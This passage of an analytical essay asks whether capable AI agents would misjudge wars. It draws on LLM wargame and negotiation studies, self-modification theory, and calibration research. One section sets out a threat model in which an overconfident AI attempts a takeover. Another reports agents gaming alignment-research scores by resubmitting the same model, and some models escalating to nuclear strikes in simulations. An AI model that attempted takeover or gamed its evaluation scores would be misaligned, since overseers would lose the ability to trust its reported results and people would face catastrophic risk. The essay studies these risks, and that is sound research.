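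*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents and also revealed the other side's type to them. The smaller agents had trouble acting on this information, while uncertainty about the other side held the stronger ones back. This suggests private information matters more as agents improve, because weak agents make poor use of what they learn. Agreement rates alone miss differences between agents. Among those that made a deal at least 97% of the time, scores for the value they gained ranged from 0.52 to 0.69.

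The crises were simulated, and most of these negotiations were over imaginary money. Liang and Xu describe one exception, Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings, and the more capable agents bought for less and sold for more.

### Better judgment and more conflict

The experiments give little evidence that more capable models judge their rivals more accurately. Payne tested only three models, too few to reveal a trend, and the most accurate forecaster, Claude Sonnet 4, was the oldest. The negotiation studies suggest that stronger models judge their own interests better and make more use of what they know about the other side, but this is different from predicting its moves.

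Better forecasts did not come with less conflict in Payne's games either. Claude chose a move at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini, the worst forecaster, and 64% for GPT-5.2. These figures do not measure nuclear use exactly, because they include accidents and some of the options above that level are threats rather than strikes. The models differed even more when they played themselves. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7, although each rated the other's signals as highly credible. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which also found each other credible, played all 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

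Payne's rules help to explain this. A model that correctly expects its rival to choose 125 gains territory by choosing 350, so it can use an accurate forecast to decide how far to escalate. GPT-5.2's opponents learned that it usually held back, and they exploited this in the games without a deadline. If a binding settlement had been available, the same knowledge might have helped the models agree on one. Without that option, knowing that a rival is restrained makes attacking it safer, and better forecasts cannot solve this commitment problem.

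## The argument that self-improving agents would correct themselves

A defender of the narrow claim can accept these findings about present models and still expect superintelligences to judge wars well, because a superintelligence could change itself. False beliefs make an agent worse at getting whatever it wants, so an agent that can rewrite its own reasoning has a motive to fix the flaws that produce them. If this is right, capable agents will come close to the ideal even if their developers never train them to be calibrated.

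### Why an agent would remove its biases

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to act more like rational economic agents. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Suppose A and B have even odds in a war that would destroy resources worth 0.1 of the stakes on each side, and B offers an even split. If A wrongly puts its chance of winning at 70%, it values war at 0.6, refuses the offer and gets 0.4 on average. Because of its bias, A gets a tenth of the stakes less than it was offered, whatever it wanted them for.

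I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a lone decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free information before it chooses. Suppose agent A can accept 0.45 of the stakes or fight, and has a new weapon that is equally likely to work or fail. A wins 80% of the time if the weapon works and 20% if it fails. After subtracting war losses of 0.1, fighting is worth 0.7 if the weapon works and 0.1 if it fails, or 0.4 on average, so without a test A accepts 0.45. If A can first run a free and conclusive test, it fights when the weapon works and settles when it fails, which gives it 0.575 on average. A can always ignore the result, so it cannot expect the test to leave it worse off. By the same reasoning, an agent should welcome free tests of its own judgment.

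### Competition as a second pressure

Agents that never examine themselves might still lose out to more accurate rivals. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study whether markets have this effect. They show that in a complete market, where agents can trade claims on every possible event, only agents' beliefs and patience determine who keeps any wealth in the long run. Other things being equal, the market favours agents that learn by Bayes' rule and did not rule out the truth at the start.

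For example, suppose A and B start with equal wealth and bet against each other on a fair coin. B correctly gives heads a 50% chance, and A gives it 55%. If each spreads its wealth over heads and tails in proportion to its probabilities, the ratio of A's wealth to B's is multiplied by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 on heads and by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 on tails. After one heads and one tails, the ratio is 99% of what it was. The table shows A's wealth as a multiple of B's if exactly half the flips land heads.

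| A's overestimate of heads | After 100 bets | After 1,000 bets | After 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.0002 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 5 points | 0.61 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 1 point | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

The market quickly ruins an agent with a large bias, but an agent with a one-point bias could survive thousands of bets. Errors not much larger than that can prevent a deal when war costs little.

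A more patient agent can also end up richer than a more accurate one. If A saves 99% of its wealth each round and B saves 98%, A gains about 1% on B per bet by saving and loses about 0.5% through its five-point bias, so A eventually owns nearly everything.

The result can fail when markets are incomplete, because agents' payoff functions then also affect who survives. For example, an agent that overrates the return on its savings may save more and outlast an accurate rival. Probably no market covers war between superintelligences well, since a claim that pays agent A if A loses is worth little if the war destroys A. Even the theory of complete markets has needed corrections. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gave a counterexample to a theorem by Blume and Easley about when a trader's share of wealth must shrink to zero. Blume and Easley later showed that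 some conditions necessary for a trader's survival are not sufficient.

### Judging one's own repair

In the first example, A lost a tenth of the stakes by overrating its chances, but A cannot see this loss. It estimates that fighting is worth 0.6, so it would expect to lose 0.1 from a repair that led it to accept an even split. An agent will tend to reject the repair of a biased belief if it uses that belief to judge the repair.

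Good's theorem has a similar limit, because the agent calculates the expected gain from its own probabilities. Suppose the weapon test gives random results, A believes it is conclusive, and A's true chance of winning is 50% whatever the test shows. A expects to get 0.575 by following the test. In fact, it gets 0.4 in the half of cases where it fights and 0.45 in the half where it settles. The average is 0.425, which is less than A would have had without the test.

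A can break this circle by checking its forecasts against results that do not depend on its opinion. If it makes 1,000 forecasts about events of the next day, and the events it called 70% likely happen half the time, it can see the error and correct for it. But to correct its forecasts of war, A must also accept that the same error affects them, and corrections for one kind of question often fail on another. Asking a copy of itself to check is not enough either. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the copies that looked for bugs were still overconfident.

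### Trusting a successor

An agent that thoroughly rewrites itself is building a successor, and must decide whether to trust the successor's reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a difficulty with this. Suppose an agent A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, because it is building the successor to think of things that A has not. A therefore has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

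If the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove every action safe, including ones that A knows to be dangerous. A's general proof would therefore imply that its own axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which extends Gödel's result, implies that A can prove "if the successor proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that A can already prove safe. A could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then the axioms would get weaker with each generation.

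*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Real AI systems rarely act on proofs, so the obstacle the theorem poses may not apply to them. In the paper, one version of an agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The paper sketches conditions under which agents trust their later selves.

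Their simplest proof covers an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in a single step. Whatever it could achieve by changing itself later, it could also achieve by planning to behave that way from the start, so it gains nothing by changing itself. This assumes that the agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find the proof unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out all its responses in advance.

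An agent that decides case by case may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. To prove that such an agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such problems don't arise, an assumption they call unjustifiable. They then try to replace it with weaker assumptions.

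These proofs use the agent's own probabilities. An agent that wrongly expects to win any war can also satisfy their conditions, and it would then see no reason to change how it bargains. Trust between an agent and its successors could therefore preserve a bias as easily as good judgment.

### When a false belief pays

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, restate Omohundro's argument with two exceptions. An agent may not want to become rational if its goals include being irrational. It also may not want to if others would treat it worse for being rational, an exception that matters for bargaining.

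In 2011, Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in which overconfident individuals do better than accurate ones if the prize is large enough compared with the damage from a fight. Individuals in the model claim a prize when they think they are stronger than their rival. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a fight does 0.2 worth of damage to A, and A has a 40% chance of winning. By claiming, A gains 0.2 on average if the rival fights and 1 if it does not. An accurate A misses out on this gain because it knows it is weaker, while an A overconfident enough to think it is stronger claims the prize. But the bias helps only because the rule for claiming is poor. An accurate agent that claims whenever its chance of winning is above 20% does at least as well as an overconfident one, so a capable agent would not need to be overconfident.

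A false belief can still be useful if the rival can see it. Suppose two sides have even odds of winning a war, war costs each of them 0.1 of the prize's value, and they always settle at the middle of the bargaining range. Each can make itself sincerely believe that it has a 65% chance of winning, so that it refuses any share below 0.55. If only one side, A, does this, the range for its share runs from 0.55 to 0.60, and it gets 0.575 instead of 0.5. If both do it, no split is acceptable to both, and they fight.

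| | B is accurate | B is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| A is accurate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.425, 0.575 |
| A is overconfident | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best if it alone is overconfident. If they choose at the same time, the game has an equilibrium in which each installs the overconfident belief three times in four, and they fight in 56% of disputes. Capable agents would then be fighting because of misperception, which would refute the narrow claim.

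But an agent that can rewrite itself can get the same advantage in a better way, by changing its goals. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one changes its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably give it $80. If both make this change, they get nothing. Changing its goals lets an agent bargain harder without distorting the forecasts it needs for other decisions, such as when to arm. They think an agent would do this only if others could at least partly observe its goals, but a false belief would also have to be partly visible to help in bargaining. So capable agents would probably prefer to change their goals or bind themselves to a demand rather than adopt false beliefs, and the resulting wars would count against the strong claim but not the narrow one.

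Competition might reward goals that make an AI's promises and threats more effective, rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs that have the same technology and do not coordinate, in a world where falling slightly behind is fatal. They expect the survivors to give up nearly all their original goals for goals of this kind.

### Learning about events that rarely happen

Scientists correct many of their errors by testing ideas and seeing which ones fail. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. They consider AI agents that would help assess whether a more advanced successor is safe, and argue that these assessments could be badly overconfident even if no agent meant to deceive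 anyone. Developers might find out that an assessment was too optimistic only after a catastrophe.

A superintelligence that estimates its chances in a war has the same problem, because it cannot fight a thousand wars to check its estimates. It can gather a lot of indirect evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that pieces of evidence may share errors. Suppose A starts from even odds, and ten studies that are each right 70% of the time all predict that A would win. If their errors are independent, A should be 99.98% sure of winning. If all ten rely on the same simulator, and so are right or wrong together, A should be only 70% sure. AI agents with the same parameters and training data are especially likely to make the same errors, so an agent that consults many copies of itself could become far too confident.

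Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easy to check and rely on the skill to carry over, or they could break a hard judgment into parts that someone can check. For a self-improving agent, the first remedy again assumes that good calibration on ordinary questions extends to war.

### Acting before the repair is complete

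Agents may also have too little time to correct themselves. According to one argument about AI takeover, the first AI to make a serious attempt may be overconfident. The argument assumes that progress is gradual, that several AIs have similar abilities, and that they are no more cautious than humans. These AIs will probably differ in how well they judge their own abilities, so before any of them can take over the world, one may wrongly believe that it can and try first. Such an AI might be very good at tasks with plenty of feedback, such as influencing public opinion, but much worse at predicting how a war would go. One proponent put the chance of something like this above 10%.

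The number of AIs matters a great deal. Suppose each has a 20% chance of success and would attempt a takeover if it estimated its chance at above 50%. Suppose also that their estimates are right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve.

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one attempts it, typical error of 10 points | Typical error of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 11% |
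| 50 | 7% | 68% |
| 500 | 49% | practically certain |

An AI that understood this could correct for it. If 499 similar AIs have considered the same opportunity and held back, their restraint is evidence that the 500th has overestimated its chances. If the AIs are copies of one model, their errors will be similar, so there are fewer independent chances that one of them will make an attempt.

One critic doubts that an AI that intelligent could be so wrong about its chances, and expects training to weed out badly calibrated AIs, for example because they lose money on the stock market. This should work for skills that are easy to test, but the argument that superintelligences could fight by mistake is about skills that are hard to test. The critic also thinks that an AI that misunderstands the world is more likely to cause a catastrophe while trying to align its successors than while attempting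 a takeover.

Proponents accept that an AI would become well calibrated if it had enough time, but they think competition with other AIs might rush it. Even a well-calibrated AI might act on poor odds if it expected a rival with different goals to act first. That would be a commitment problem, like preventive war, rather than misperception. One suggestion is that the AIs could all hold back on the understanding that whichever one eventually took over would also serve the others' goals. One proponent replied that such cooperation is probably harder to develop than good calibration.

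If an early AI went to war because it misjudged its chances in this way, defenders of the narrow claim could still hold that claim by saying the AI was not yet capable enough, but misperception would still have caused the war.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

AI systems already do some of the research that self-improvement would require. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on one processor, and read each other's results.

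One of the ten faults was concealing uncertainty, or answering confidently instead of signalling what the model does not know. The agents worked on this fault in Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. One of the scores they tried to improve measured the calibration error of its stated confidence. With their best method, the model also did better than the original on a test of uncertainty about science questions that the agents had never seen.

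The agents needed little human help to find methods. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their proposals and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a researcher's proposal did no better than those that chose their own direction. The rules also forbade the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and about three quarters of their methods used the faulty model's own answers as training data. A model can therefore become better at signalling uncertainty without a better-calibrated teacher.

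Chen and colleagues, rather than the agents, decided what to repair, though. They chose ten faults that researchers had already studied widely, selected the tests and inspected examples by hand, and picked models with plenty of room for improvement. The choice of tests matters because a repair that works on one test may not work on similar ones. When agents worked with only one test of whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related test and made the model worse on another.

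The agents in these experiments also repaired other models, not themselves. In the case closest to repairing a successor, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults at once, again including concealed uncertainty. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. So an AI can improve a model at least as capable as itself when it has a measure of success to work towards, though people again supplied the measure.

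Some agents tried to improve their scores without improving the model. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. A self-improving agent that accepted changes based on noisy scores could overestimate its progress in the same way, even if it was trying to be honest.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can make a model overconfident. They also point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or rare to have a test. They suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation of AI will have, so that developers can prepare tests in advance.
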